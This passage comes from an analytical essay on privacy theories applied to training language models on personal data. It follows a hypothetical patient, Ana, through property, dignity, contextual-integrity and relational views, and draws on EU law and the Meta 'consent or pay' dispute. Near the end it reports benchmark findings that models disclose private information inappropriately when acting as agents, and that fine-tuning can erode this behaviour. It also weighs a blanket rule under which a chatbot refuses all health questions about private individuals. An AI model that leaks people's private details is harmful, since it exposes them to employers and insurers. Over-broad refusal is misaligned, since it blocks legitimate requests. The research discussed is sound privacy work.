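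Suppose a recruitment company offers Ana €5,000 for the permanent right to use her medical history in a model that predicts which job applicants will take sick leave. The property view allows the sale if she is happy with the price. On the control version of the dignity view, the deal is valid only if she understood it and could easily have refused, and she may end it next year. On the limit version, it is void because the model exists to treat sick people as bad risks, and her consent cannot make that acceptable.

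The differences are smaller in ordinary chatbot training. Under the control version, the developer must ask Ana before it *collects* her post, because in 2014 she chose to tell other patients about her illness and has made no choice about language models. If the developer cannot find her, it must leave the post out, as it must under the property view. Under the limit version, the developer's duties depend first on the model's purpose. It must keep her diagnosis out of any system that profiles people by their health, even if she has consented. For a general chatbot, it may be enough to remove her name and town, so that the model learns about the illness but not about her. In this case the limit version requires less of the developer than the control version does.

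Under the control version, the company must comply when Ana requests *erasure* because she no longer agrees. She does not have to show that an employer saw the chatbot's answer. Similarly, if a patient tells a doctor to stop an examination, the doctor stops without first asking what harm continuing would do. Under the limit version, Ana also cannot give up this right, so a contract in which she promised never to request erasure would have no effect.

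Ana's claim to *unlearning* depends on what the weights still contain. On the control version, if someone can extract her diagnosis from the model, the developer is still using it against her will and must remove it, or withdraw the model if removal fails. If no one can extract anything about her, she has little left to decide about. On the limit version, the developer's duty depends on what the model does to people. Blocking answers about Ana might be enough where the danger is exposure, but the recruitment company would have to scrap its model even if every patient in the training data had consented.

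*Auditing* becomes a duty to inform people, because the German court was concerned about citizens who cannot tell who knows what about them. On the control version, the developer must be able to tell Ana whether it trained on her post and whether the model can repeat it. On the limit version, the developer must test the model before release, even if nobody has asked it to. Neither version requires the developer to calculate how much her post contributed to the model, a figure needed under the property view that nobody can measure well.

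### Not a commodity, in EU law

The European Commission proposed in 2015 that consumer law should also protect people who "pay" for digital services with data. A customer who had given an app personal data would have remedies if the app did not work, just like a customer who had paid money. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent institution that advises EU lawmakers, supported the aim but objected to treating data as a means of payment.

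In *Opinion 4/2017*, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) compared the market for personal data to the market for live human organs, which exists but which legislatures should not endorse. It argued that people cannot make a fundamental right the subject of a simple commercial transaction, even when the data are about them. The EDPS also argued, more practically, that customers who pay €10 know what they have given, while customers who hand over data usually don't, because privacy policies describe the uses in vague phrases about improving the service.

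When the European Parliament took up the idea, the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2017) welcomed the result, calling it a fundamental principle that personal data "cannot be compared to a price". The preamble of the final law, the Digital Content Directive of 2019, states that personal data are not a commodity, but its binding articles extend consumer protection to contracts in which people provide data instead of money. Lawmakers dropped the language of payment but kept the protection, which makes sense only because people do exchange their data for digital products.

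A dispute over advertising tested the principle on a much larger scale. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that Facebook users must be free to refuse data processing that the service does not need, and that Meta, Facebook's owner, must offer those who refuse an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". That November, Meta began asking users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe to accept advertising based on their data or to pay at least €9.99 a month. Critics called this "consent or pay", and noyb filed a complaint, arguing that people should not have to pay for a fundamental right. In April 2024 the EDPB concluded that large platforms will in most cases not obtain valid consent if they offer only these two choices, and urged them to consider a free version with less intrusive advertising.

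In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, rather than under data protection law. It found that between March and November 2024 Meta had failed to offer a version that used less personal data but was otherwise equivalent. Meta, which had cut its prices and added a free option with less personalized advertising in November 2024, challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta had agreed to give EU users, from January 2026, a clearer choice between fully personalized advertising and advertising that uses less of their data.

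The decisions gave people a better choice but did not outlaw the fee, so a company may still charge people who want to keep their data to themselves. A chatbot company could make a similar offer, with a free version for customers who let it train on their conversations and a paid version for everyone else. By the EDPB's reasoning, a large company would probably also need to offer a free version that doesn't train on conversations. None of this would help Ana directly, because she is not a customer and nobody offered her a choice.

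Elsewhere EU law draws on both versions. It follows the control version by letting people withdraw consent at any time, but weakens it by allowing data to be used without consent on other grounds, such as legitimate interests. It follows the limit version in a few places. The GDPR allows national law to keep the ban on using health data even when a person explicitly consents, and the EU's AI Act forbids some kinds of social scoring whether or not people agree to them. EU case law also partly fits Bloustein's point about harm. In 2014, in a case about Google's search results, the Court of Justice held that a person can have a right to the removal of links without showing that they caused any prejudice. But in 2023 it held that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation, and that the claimant must show some damage, though it need not be serious.

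### Paternalism, vagueness and free speech

The economist in Kang and Buchner's dialogue thinks that people who want dignity will buy it, and that if they don't, they did not want it much, whatever academics believe. This objection is weak against the control version, which leaves the choice to Ana, but serious against the limit version. A woman with a rare disease may need money, want to sell her records to a drug company, and resent a law that treats the sale as degrading. Defenders of the limit version can reply that financial pressure makes her choice less free, but poor people also take dangerous jobs, and governments mostly regulate those jobs without banning them. Revocable consent seems a better answer for most cases. The woman could take the money and change her mind later, though buyers would pay less for a permission that she can withdraw.

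The same economist complains that nobody knows how to apply "dignity" in practice. Whitman strengthens this complaint by showing how much people's sense of privacy varies. The French avoid talking about their salaries but will sunbathe topless, and many Americans do the reverse. If intuitions differ that much, a developer cannot decide which pages to filter out by asking what any person would find degrading.

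The census judgment is the best evidence that courts can turn the idea into workable rules. The Federal Constitutional Court used dignity mainly as the reason for having rules, and decided most of the case by applying them. It found the questionnaire compatible with human dignity, and it struck down the data transfers by asking whether the law was clear and whether each authority could use the records only for a proper purpose. The only practice it ruled out on the ground of dignity was the cataloguing of whole personalities.

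The dignity view also conflicts with free speech. In 1819 the French politician Pierre-Paul Royer-Collard, a champion of press freedom, declared that private life must be "walled off" and that nobody could lawfully publish even true facts about it. A developer that applied this rule to its training data would have to drop a good deal of biography, journalism and history. Warren and Brandeis allowed for matters of public interest. In their example, a newspaper may report that a candidate for Congress has a speech impediment, but not that a shy private citizen has one. An editor can make this distinction one person at a time, but an automatic filter applied to billions of pages will sometimes remove facts about the candidate and keep facts about the private citizen.

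If Ana's sister had written the post about caring for her, Ana's control over it would also affect the sister's account of her own life. This conflict is milder in training than in publishing, because the developer can leave the post out of the dataset while it stays on the forum for other patients to read. The developer might object that the public benefits from a model trained on a wide range of text. That is a strong reason to train on descriptions of the illness, but hardly a reason to keep Ana's name attached to hers.

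### One part in fifty billion

A developer can also argue that its use of the post is too slight to offend anyone. Ana's 300 tokens are one part in fifty billion of a dataset the size of FineWeb, and each adjustment they cause to the weights is tiny. It may seem absurd to say that the company has treated her as a mere object.

The census judgment partly answers this. If no data are insignificant in themselves, the right measure is what someone can do with the result, not the size of the contribution. A model that gives her diagnosis to anyone who types in her name and town fully exposes it, however small her share of the dataset.

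The judgment also contains the developer's best defence. A model that has learned only how patients in general describe their illnesses looks rather like a statistic, and the court accepted that everyone's data may be used to produce statistics for purposes not specified in advance. But it attached conditions that developers training on web text mostly do not meet. Statistical offices had to remove names as soon as they could, while the compilers of public datasets mask email addresses but leave names in place. A statute also limited what German census officials could do with the answers, and no comparable statute authorized the copying of Ana's post.

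Some defenders of dignity would say that the company wronged Ana when it copied her data, even if the model retained nothing about her. This view is hard to accept because it would also condemn every census. A more defensible version says that the company wrongs Ana by using information that still identifies her, unless she has agreed or a law justifies the use. On that version, the wrong starts with the copy in the dataset and continues in the weights only if someone can recover her diagnosis from them.

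### Data personalism

In *Personal Data as a Human Right*, Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026) propose a system of governance based on the view that dignity sets limits nobody can waive. They defend *data personalism*, the position that personal data are "rights-laden emanations of the person" and not ordinary commodities. The limits include "categorical red lines" where a person's nominal consent cannot justify extracting data or automating high-stakes decisions. To put this into practice, they propose "Dignity-by-Design", a set of principles, checklists and audits that organizations would apply to their own systems.

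Their distrust of consent fits Ana's case. She could not have judged in 2014 what it would mean to train a chatbot on her post, because such chatbots did not exist, and a tick-box on the forum would not have helped her. They are also right to worry about inference, which they consider the main source of power over people today. A rule that covered only stored records would not apply when a chatbot guesses Ana's illness from her other posts, whether or not it guesses correctly.

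Calling personal data an "emanation" of the person does not by itself settle how the law should treat the data. A person's voice, handwriting, reputation and tax returns all emanate from the person in some sense, and the law has good reasons to treat each of them differently. Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues also accept that the law may allow the use of personal data on grounds other than consent. The red lines would rule out the recruitment company's model but not obviously a general chatbot trained on Ana's post, so the hardest question in her case would still depend on which grounds the law accepts.

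They regard personal data as a factor of production and want people to share in the proceeds, but without reducing dignity to a price. Paying Ana for her consent would be close to the trade that the EDPS compared with selling organs. The two aims are compatible only if she gives up nothing in return for the money. A data dividend could work this way, with Ana receiving her dollar a year whether or not she let the developer keep her post.

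## The view that information should follow the norms of its context

On the property view, and on the control version of the dignity view, Ana's complaint begins with the fact that nobody asked her. Nissenbaum gives consent a smaller role. In *Privacy in Context* she argues that people mostly want information to flow appropriately, and she denies that privacy is a right to control information about oneself or to restrict access to it. Tax offices learn what people earn and landlords learn whether tenants can pay, and few people regard either as an invasion of privacy.

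The theory grew out of a gap in most accounts of privacy, which offered little against a company that records what any passer-by could see. Nissenbaum (1998) argued that people keep some claim to privacy over information gathered in public, and her *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) proposed a reason. It draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that society consists of separate spheres, such as medicine, education and the market, each with its own rules. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of medical settings, where it is appropriate to describe one's physical condition but not one's salary. Moving information out of its sphere can break the rules even if the information was never secret.

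### Ana's post in five parameters

Nissenbaum holds that judging an information flow requires knowing five things about it: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms of transmission, which she calls the transmission principle. *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) gives the example of a mortgage. The applicant is the subject, a credit bureau is the sender, the bank is the recipient, the information is a credit report, and the terms are that the applicant has signed a waiver. If the bureau sent the same report to a dating site, most applicants would be angry. Consent is only one possible transmission principle, and others include confidence, sale, reciprocity and legal compulsion.

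The table fills in the parameters for Ana's post.

| Flow | Subject | Sender | Recipient | Information type | Terms of transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum to fellow patients | Ana, as a patient | Ana, asking for help | Other patients who read the forum | Name, home town, diagnosis, question about treatment | In exchange for advice; Ana can read the replies and delete the post |
| Forum to model to any user | Ana, as someone a stranger looks up | The company, through its chatbot | Anyone who types in her name and town, including an employer | The diagnosis without her question, and possibly a wrong diagnosis | On request, in a commercial service; Ana does not know about it and gets nothing back |

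Ana is the subject of both flows, though in the second she is no longer acting as a patient. Both flows also contain the same diagnosis, if the chatbot gets it right. The sender, recipient and terms are different, and the new recipients include the people patients most want to keep their illnesses from.

The second row combines two flows, one from the forum to the developer and one from the chatbot to its user. Either can be appropriate even if the other is not. If the model could never reveal anything about Ana, the developer would only have to justify having received her post.

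Training also exposes a gap in the theory. If the forum's own operator trained a model on the posts, nobody new would receive any information until the chatbot answered a question, so none of the five parameters would change during training. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a parameter for use. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) writes that she is increasingly persuaded, partly because a company can avoid limits on sharing data by taking over the company that holds the data.

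### How a new flow can be justified

The next step is to compare the flow with the norms of its setting. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, distinguish three results. If the flow conforms to the norms, the analysis ends. If it breaches a norm, or if no norm covers it (a lacuna), someone has to evaluate the flow.

Breaking a context's norms counts against a new flow of information, but does not settle whether the flow is wrong. Nissenbaum gives established norms the benefit of the doubt because she presumes that they reflect a settled compromise between many interests. But she thinks a theory that rejected every departure from them would also reject much useful technology.

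The developer could argue that Ana's case falls into a gap in the norms, since patients in 2014 had none about language models. This is plausible for the training but much less so for the chatbot's answer, because patients' groups had a norm against telling members' employers about their illnesses long before chatbots existed.

The evaluation has three layers, starting with the interests of everyone affected. Ana may lose a job, the employer avoids someone who may need sick leave, the company earns money, and other patients get better answers about the illness. If enough patients benefit, a simple count might favour the company.

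The next layer concerns moral and political values, such as fairness and autonomy. These count against the company, because Ana carries the risk while others get most of the benefit, and she cannot contest an answer she never sees.

The last layer, which sets the theory apart from most others, concerns the purposes of the context. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear that medical information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers other people's health as well as their own. Similarly, if posts on a patients' forum reach employers, patients will leave out details or stop posting, and the advice will get worse for everyone, including any company that later wants to train on it.

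The purposes of a context can also count against a patient's wishes. Doctors must report some contagious diseases to public health officials, even if the patient objects. In Ana's case, the forum's purpose gives some support to a model that learns from patients' accounts of side effects, because the model helps other patients cope, but it doesn't justify keeping Ana's name attached to her account. The limit version of the dignity view led to a similar result for a general chatbot, but here the result depends on the forum. If a mayor announced an illness at a press conference to explain a resignation, the developer could keep the mayor's name.

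### Why "publicly available" does not settle the matter

Nissenbaum argues that the developer's most natural defence, that anyone could read the post, leaves out most of the parameters. In her example, ten people who each glance into a shopping cart on a different occasion learn much less than one party that records all ten. A street camera changes the terms on which people are seen, because they cannot see who is watching them. A court record also has different readers online than in a courthouse.

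A stranger who opened the forum thread would see a patient asking for help, the date, and the replies. The chatbot gives a fact about a named woman without that context, and she cannot delete it the way she can delete her post.

This argument is weaker if a search engine already displayed Ana's post to anyone who typed in her name, because the employer could have found it in 2014 and the chatbot would add less than the table suggests. Nissenbaum could reply that the search engine's flow was also open to challenge, and that one inappropriate flow does not excuse another. Still, the more widely the search engine had already spread the post, the less of the damage Ana could blame on the developer.

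Much also depends on what counts as the context. In 2012 the Obama White House proposed that companies use personal data in ways consistent with the context in which consumers provided them. Nissenbaum found that companies read "context" as the technical platform, the industry or their own business model. If the context is the platform, Ana has no complaint, because she posted on the open web, where crawlers have copied pages for decades. If it is the business model, the company more or less sets its own rules. The principle restrains companies only if the context is a social sphere, in this case patients helping patients. The same question applies to the "reasonable expectations" that EU law takes into account.

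Some evidence suggests that people do not think public pages are free for anyone to use. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners whether companies should be allowed to train on public data without explicit consent. Among the public, 90 per cent were opposed and 4 per cent were in favour. Among the practitioners, 64 per cent were opposed and 31 per cent were in favour. Loakman and Lin recruited people through email lists and social media, so the sample does not represent any population. They also discuss the answers mainly as views about copyright, so the survey is weak evidence about health forums.

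### What a developer would have to do

Under contextual integrity, a developer collecting data would have to judge it source by source, first sorting websites, or sections of them, by setting. Dolma's filters select only by type of information, so they treat a plumber's advertised phone number like a patient's. The developer could instead use the plumber's page as it stands and strip names and towns from a patients' forum. It should reject clinic records that reached the web through a breach.

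Sorting millions of sites this way takes a lot of work, and a large discussion site may contain hundreds of contexts. But the developer would not have to find Ana and ask her. Having to do that makes both the property view and the control version of the dignity view hard to apply to web data.

On *erasure*, Ana could demand an end to inappropriate flows, but not necessarily the deletion of every copy. The developer would have to drop her named post from its dataset, but an archive that showed the page only to web historians might have a good case for keeping it. A politician who asked to have a voting record erased would fail, because voters are supposed to know how their representatives vote. The drawback is that somebody has to judge each request, whereas under the control version the company simply complies.

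Whether the developer must remove data from the weights depends on which flow is inappropriate. If only the chatbot's answers are, output suppression may be enough, as long as the developer keeps the weights private. If it publishes them, everyone who downloads them becomes a recipient, and a filter on the developer's own chatbot does not restrict what they can extract, so the developer would have to remove the diagnosis first or not publish. If the developer should never have received the data, as with the clinic records, blocking answers does not fix this, and the developer would have to delete its copy and remove whatever someone could still recover from the weights.

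An audit would have to test what a model discloses in each context, as well as what it recalls verbatim. A model might tell an employer that Ana is ill without reproducing a sentence of her post, while reciting a mayor's speech word for word might wrong nobody. Auditors would therefore pose as an employer, an insurer and a curious neighbour and ask about Ana. They would also pose as a patient and ask about the illness, because a chatbot that refused to discuss it at all would block an appropriate flow.

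### Tests of language models against contextual norms

Brown, Lee and colleagues applied these ideas to language models in *What Does It Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022). They argued that masking personal details and differential privacy both assume that private information has clear boundaries, which it lacks in ordinary language. They concluded that developers should train on text that people explicitly produced for public use. Ana's post would fail this test because she wrote it for patients, even though others could see it.

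ConfAIde, a 2023 set of tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues, gave models short scenarios containing secrets and compared their behaviour with people's. In 39 per cent of cases GPT-4 revealed private information that people would have withheld, and ChatGPT did so in 57 per cent. OpenAI has since replaced both models, but the problem persists in newer ones.

Later tests measure what models do as well as what they say. PrivacyLens, from 2024, has 493 scenarios based on privacy regulations, research and norms gathered from the public. The model acts as an assistant with tools and fails if its final action, such as sending an email, shares information inappropriate for the recipient. According to *IDP-Bench* (2026), leading models leaked private information in more than a quarter of the interactions. Models often behaved differently when carrying out a task than when answering a direct question,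 so an auditor who only asked a model whether it should tell an employer about Ana's illness could get a falsely reassuring answer.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for reasoning about which details a task requires and withholding the rest. Training on only about 700 synthetic examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure on PrivacyLens, and the model remained useful for the tasks.

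Training can also undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that harmless-looking fine-tuning can stop a model from following contextual norms. The researchers fine-tuned GPT models for one pass through new data with default settings, then tested them on all 493 PrivacyLens scenarios and 100 from CIMemories, another test based on contextual integrity. A company that fine-tunes an audited model would therefore have to audit it again.

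*Privacy Conductor* (2026) reviews earlier tests of office assistants that work from retrieved documents and reports that larger models and deeper reasoning also did not solve the problem.

These tests are only indirectly relevant to Ana's case. They mostly put the secret in the conversation, the documents or the assistant's memory and measure how the model handles it. Ana's diagnosis would come from the model's weights, and a model that reliably keeps a user's emails private may still repeat something it learned in training.

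Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, make a more basic criticism. They checked nine studies of language models against four tenets of Nissenbaum's theory: privacy is appropriate flow, appropriate flows conform to norms, five parameters define a flow, and the norms themselves need ethical evaluation. Seven studies specified all five parameters, while ConfAIde used three (the type of information, the actor and the use). Only CI-Bench treated privacy as appropriate flow. The others measured things like leaks of sensitive data or breaches of regulations. None met the two tenets about norms.

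Shvartzshnaider and Duddu think the main fault is that researchers substitute laws or survey answers for norms. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Surveys record preferences, and some patients would prefer that doctors never report contagious diseases, even though the norm of reporting them serves public health. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also found that models' judgments change with the wording of the question and the order of the possible answers, and none of the nine studies allowed for either.

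This is a strong objection to claims that a model "preserves privacy" because it scored well. It is a weaker objection to using the tests to detect failures. A model that emails a patient's diagnosis to the patient's employer has failed whether the standard is the law, survey responses or any other plausible norm, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu do not consider the earlier studies obsolete. In disputed cases, however, a score does not show whose judgment counted as correct. *Privacy Collapse*, published a year after their criticism, still marks answers against norms supplied by the benchmark.

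### Conservatism and disagreement

The legal scholar Lisa Austin objected early on that a theory based on existing norms cannot explain what is wrong with surveillance once people are used to it. Developers have trained models on scraped web pages for years. If the practice becomes normal, a company could say that copying Ana's post conforms to the norms, and under the glossary's procedure the analysis would end before anyone considered her interests.

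Nissenbaum concedes that critics may call her trust in established norms naive, because some practices are established only because they suit the powerful. She hopes the evaluation will expose these. She also says an evaluator can map a flow and judge it by interests, values and purposes without first finding an older practice to compare it with. This answers Austin's objection if evaluators also apply it to flows that already seem normal. Established norms would then lose much of their privileged position, but that may be worth accepting for data practices that companies themselves made common.

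People may also disagree about what the norms are. Nissenbaum compared search engines with libraries and concluded that search companies should keep people's queries as confidential as librarians keep readers' records. Prégent (2025) replies in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology* that norms get their authority from the setting that produced them, so a library's norms have no authority on the web. This seems too strict, since lawyers regularly reason by analogy, but the choice of analogy can decide a case. If Ana's forum is like a clinic, everything on it is confidential. If it is like a self-help group, members may pass on advice but not names. If it is like a noticeboard in a town square, she has little to complain about.

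Surveys do not settle such disputes. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 300 American ChatGPT users each read 30 short scenarios about someone sharing their chatbot conversations. The scenarios varied seven factors, including the recipient, the purpose (training AI models was one) and whether the user had consented. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details made sharing seem more appropriate. Changing the recipient from a hospital to a technology company, or the purpose from research to advertising, made no detectable difference.

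This is awkward for a theory that gives recipients so much weight, but Nissenbaum cites two earlier surveys in which people's answers depended on all five parameters. Tran and colleagues suggest that their respondents may have considered the sharing wrong regardless of who received the data. Their survey was also about chatbot conversations, not forum posts. It does fit the analysis of Ana's case on one point, since removing her name and town would do most to make the training acceptable.

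Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that if judges applied the theory, protection for individuals would gradually shrink. Companies appear in court often and can pay for good lawyers, so over time they would win the arguments about which setting is comparable and which purposes a flow serves. Legislators could limit this by writing norms for particular settings in advance. Nissenbaum notes that the privacy rules under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, already specify all five parameters. But Diamantis thinks that defenders can remove the worst dangers only by giving up defining features of the theory. Detailed statutory rules would leave judges less room to consider context. Diamantis does not claim that any rival theory would do better.

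### Models that serve every context at once

A general chatbot answers patients, employers, insurers and neighbours through the same text box, and usually cannot check who is asking. Prégent argues that when a technology upsets the norms and values of a setting, contextual integrity can evaluate it only in retrospect. If general chatbots are such a technology, the theory cannot evaluate Ana's case in time to help her. But only part of her case is new. People have long had views about whether an employer should learn an applicant's diagnosis from a patients' group, and those views apply to the chatbot's answer even if nobody knows what to think about the training.

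Knowing who is asking would not always be enough. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) sorts test scenarios into four types, and sharing is appropriate in only one of them. In another, someone may receive the information in a different context but not in the present one. For example, Ana's doctor may know her diagnosis in order to treat her, but not in order to decide whether to rent her a flat the doctor owns.

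*Privacy Conductor* moves the decision about what to disclose from the model to the system that retrieves documents for it. This may work for a hospital, which knows its staff and can label its files. A model's weights have no such labels, and the company has no record of which facts about Ana came from the forum.

A public chatbot could instead treat every user as the least suitable recipient and tell nobody about a private individual's health. That would protect Ana from the employer, and other patients would lose fairly little, since they need information about the illness and not about her. The rule would also sometimes block a legitimate request, for example if Ana's sister wanted help finding the old thread to ask the forum to delete it.

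## The objection that data tie people to one another

Most of the remedies considered so far start from Ana's post and would have a developer pay for it, ask to use it or keep it within the norms of a patients' forum. Viljoen, a law professor, thinks this approach misses the main reason companies collect data, which is to find patterns across many people and apply them to anyone who fits them, including people who never gave the company anything. Property and dignity reforms differ on what the person described by the data deserves, but both treat the claim as that person's alone.

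### Adam and Ben

Viljoen's main example is an invented company, TattooView AI, which sells police forces software that recognizes gang tattoos. It is based on a 2018 report by privacy activists that the FBI had given 19 companies and academic groups access to pictures of prisoners' and arrestees' tattoos so that they could develop such software. Suppose TattooView trains on these pictures, one of which shows Adam's tattoo, and the police then detain Ben because he has the same tattoo. A stronger right for Adam would help Ben here, because Adam would probably refuse to have his picture in the database.

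Viljoen then changes the facts. TattooView buys a social network for tattoo enthusiasts, where Adam, who has left his gang and regrets joining it, has posted a picture of his tattoo and labelled it as a gang sign. He hopes to help people identify other members. The police detain Ben as before, but now nobody has coerced Adam, and the company is using his picture as he intended. If it also pays him, there is no remaining objection under the property view or the control version of the dignity view. Ben has no claim under either view, even though he has lost his liberty.

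Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company *vertical*. It consists of the upload, the terms of service and any rights privacy law adds. The relation between Adam and Ben is *horizontal*, because they share a trait and somebody can use data about one to act on the other. The same relation connects everyone who has uploaded a picture of the tattoo to everyone who wears it. If Adam deletes his picture, the software can still recognize Ben from the other pictures. In a review for Jotwell, the law professor Ari Waldman concludes that Ben's privacy interest is independent of the interests of whoever uploaded the picture.

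Economists would call Ben's detention an externality, a cost to someone outside the deal. Viljoen accepts the description but thinks it leaves out the company's motive. A factory would eliminate its smoke if that were free, whereas TattooView's product depends on the link between Adam and Ben.

These harms also fall unevenly. In another of Viljoen's examples, Alice installs a video doorbell that shares alerts with her neighbours and the local police. Her neighbours Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black, both appear in the footage. The doorbell may make both of them safer, but an alert is more likely to lead to violence against Cara. Alice's consent is equally valid in both cases. Viljoen argues that data practices are wrong when they create or deepen such unequal relations, whether or not they also violate the person who supplied the data.

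The limit version of the dignity view is stronger than Viljoen's criticism suggests. It could forbid TattooView's software on the same ground as the recruitment company's model, because of what the software does to people like Ben, whatever Adam had agreed to. But Ben's protection would then come from a rule about how the police may treat people, not from Adam's rights over his picture.

### Inferring Ana's illness without her post

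Suppose the developer deletes Ana's post and trains a new model without it. An employer who types in her name and town now learns nothing about her health. But the employer may have her job application and public posts in which she mentions tiredness and a change of diet, and can ask the chatbot what might explain them. The chatbot may suggest her illness, because the model has learned from thousands of other patients how people with it write.

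A simplified calculation shows how little Ana's own post matters. In this example, one person in 1,000 has the illness, and 2,500 of the forum's 5,000 patients mention a certain symptom, compared with one in 100 other people. The symptom is 50 times as common in patients' writing, so if Ana mentions it, the chance that she is ill rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent. A second, independent clue that is 20 times as common among patients raises it to 50 per cent. Without Ana's post, the forum would have 2,499 mentions among 4,999 patients, and the final figure would change by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A language model does not do this calculation, but its training gives it associations of the same kind.

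A healthy woman who wrote the same things would also get 50 per cent and might also lose the job, even though she has no illness to hide and no post to delete.

The Predictive Privacy Project cites a 2019 study that inferred depression, psychosis, diabetes and high blood pressure from Facebook data. *You Still See Me* (2024) adds that language models can infer sensitive facts from text with no obvious identifying details. Even differential privacy, which limits the effect of any single record, does not prevent such inferences, because the patterns behind them come from all the records together.

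None of Ana's rights over her own data stops the model from learning the pattern. She cannot sell, withhold or erase the other patients' posts, and those patients may be glad to help train a medical chatbot. If they sell their posts, the price of hers falls. Viljoen, in *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, points out that nobody can normally consent on another person's behalf, yet data collection has this effect all the time. A genetic test, for example, also reveals something about the customer's relatives. Ana can be in Adam's position too. If her illness is hereditary, her post gives an insurer a reason to suspect that her sister has it. The property view and the control version of the dignity view would let Ana alone decide whether to publish the post.

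She does have a claim once the chatbot produces an answer. A statement that she probably has the illness is information about her, so EU law treats it as personal data even if it is a guess. But she would have to find out about it, and by then the employer would have read it. *Algorithms that Remember* (2018) identified a gap in data protection law, which gave people no rights over a model after it was built and before someone decided how to use it. The EDPB has since narrowed this gap for models from which someone can extract personal data. The gap would remain for a model that has learned only how patients in general write.

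Viljoen makes a similar point with the example of Amy, who is in early pregnancy. An advertiser might buy this fact from her fertility app, or calculate a 95 per cent probability that she is pregnant from traits she shares with women known to be pregnant. Amy has the same reason to want privacy in both cases, but control over her own records helps her only in the first. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) finds the same weakness in the usual definitions of privacy. They hardly count it as a violation when a model trained to predict students' course results is repurposed to infer their social background or psychological traits, because the students supplied the data or the data were already public.

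Hiding a fact can encourage people to guess it. Some American states forbid private employers to ask about criminal convictions on application forms. Research that Viljoen cites suggests that employers under such laws are more likely to discriminate against young Black applicants, presumably because they use race to guess what they may no longer ask. By the same reasoning, deleting Ana's post will not protect her from an employer determined to avoid sick staff. A ban on using any estimate of an applicant's health, whatever its source, would protect both her and the healthy woman if someone enforced it. Each woman could sue under such a ban, so an individual right can deal with the consequences of an inference if it governs how employers treat people rather than who controls which data.

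### Whether contextual integrity escapes

Viljoen counts Nissenbaum among the writers who explain privacy by its value to society, because Nissenbaum's theory relies on social norms. But Viljoen argues that these writers still base their accounts on individual autonomy. They condemn data practices for weakening people's ability to know their own minds and act on their choices, and say the social effects make this harm worse or harder to prevent. Viljoen, by contrast, considers inequality a wrong in itself.

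This seems only partly fair to Nissenbaum. An evaluator who applied her theory to TattooView would consider Ben's interests as well as Adam's consent, because the software also sends the police information about Ben, who is the subject of that flow. The theory also accepts compulsory reporting of contagious diseases, which is hard to explain by the patient's autonomy. In Ana's case, an employer who receives a guess about her health gets it outside any medical setting, so the theory counts against the guess much as it counts against a disclosure.

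Contextual integrity deals less well with the training that makes the guess possible. Its five parameters describe one flow at a time, and each patient's post may reach the model acceptably, with the name removed and for a good medical purpose. The model can pick out sick applicants only because the developer combines thousands of posts. An evaluator could consider that risk when judging whether the flows serve the forum's purposes, but the theory has no rule for choosing the evaluator or for giving patients, applicants and others affected a say.

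### Governing data together

Viljoen's answer is to let people decide together how data are used, and she explains why with an example. A company, Watercorp, and a city's public water authority, Waterorg, both record every household's water use. Watercorp may sell what it learns to advertisers, insurers and employers. Waterorg uses its records to plan for droughts, which hit the poorest districts hardest. A resident called Cate objects to Waterorg's scheme, but a right to withhold her own records would achieve little, since Waterorg can estimate her habits from similar households nearby. If many residents used such a right, the plans would get worse for everyone, and most of all for the poorest.

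So Viljoen would give Cate a vote on what the authority collects and why, and would accept compulsory collection if the decision and its purpose were legitimate. Watercorp would still be at fault even if every household consented and was paid, because the households have no say in what it does with the patterns. In Ana's case, people with a rare illness may need a model trained on many patients' accounts, and if enough patients withdrew their posts, the others would get worse answers.

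Viljoen points to several institutions that come close to this idea. Barcelona set up a civic data trust to manage the city's data as a commons. According to Phenomenal World's *Data as Property?* (2020), residents gained more say over what the city collects and why, and the city secured stronger rights over residents' data in its contracts with technology companies. The German politician Andrea Nahles proposed a larger, national trust that would take over companies' data after a fixed number of years, much as a drug patent expires.

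A *data trust* in the narrower sense is a private arrangement in which people pool their data, or their rights over them, and independent trustees negotiate with companies that want to use them. Sidewalk Labs, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, proposed a civic data trust for a planned "smart" neighbourhood in Toronto after residents campaigned against the scheme. Viljoen objects that the proposal bundled permission to collect data with permission to use them, and that it tightened private control over the more sensitive information. Members of trade unions have a clearer common interest. The WeClock app helps workers and unions collect their own data. Labour activists elsewhere gather evidence of unpaid wages and safety violations, which they hope to use in bargaining over the algorithms that manage people at work.

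The most developed examples come from the Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, describes Te Hiku Media, a charity that tribes in the far north set up more than 30 years ago to revive the Māori language. It has built AI tools, including an app that teaches pronunciation, and lets other developers use the software behind the app if they sign a binding agreement not to use it for surveillance, tracking or mining Māori data. Te Hiku calls these agreements *kaitiakitanga* (stewardship) licences, and their terms draw on tribal protocols.

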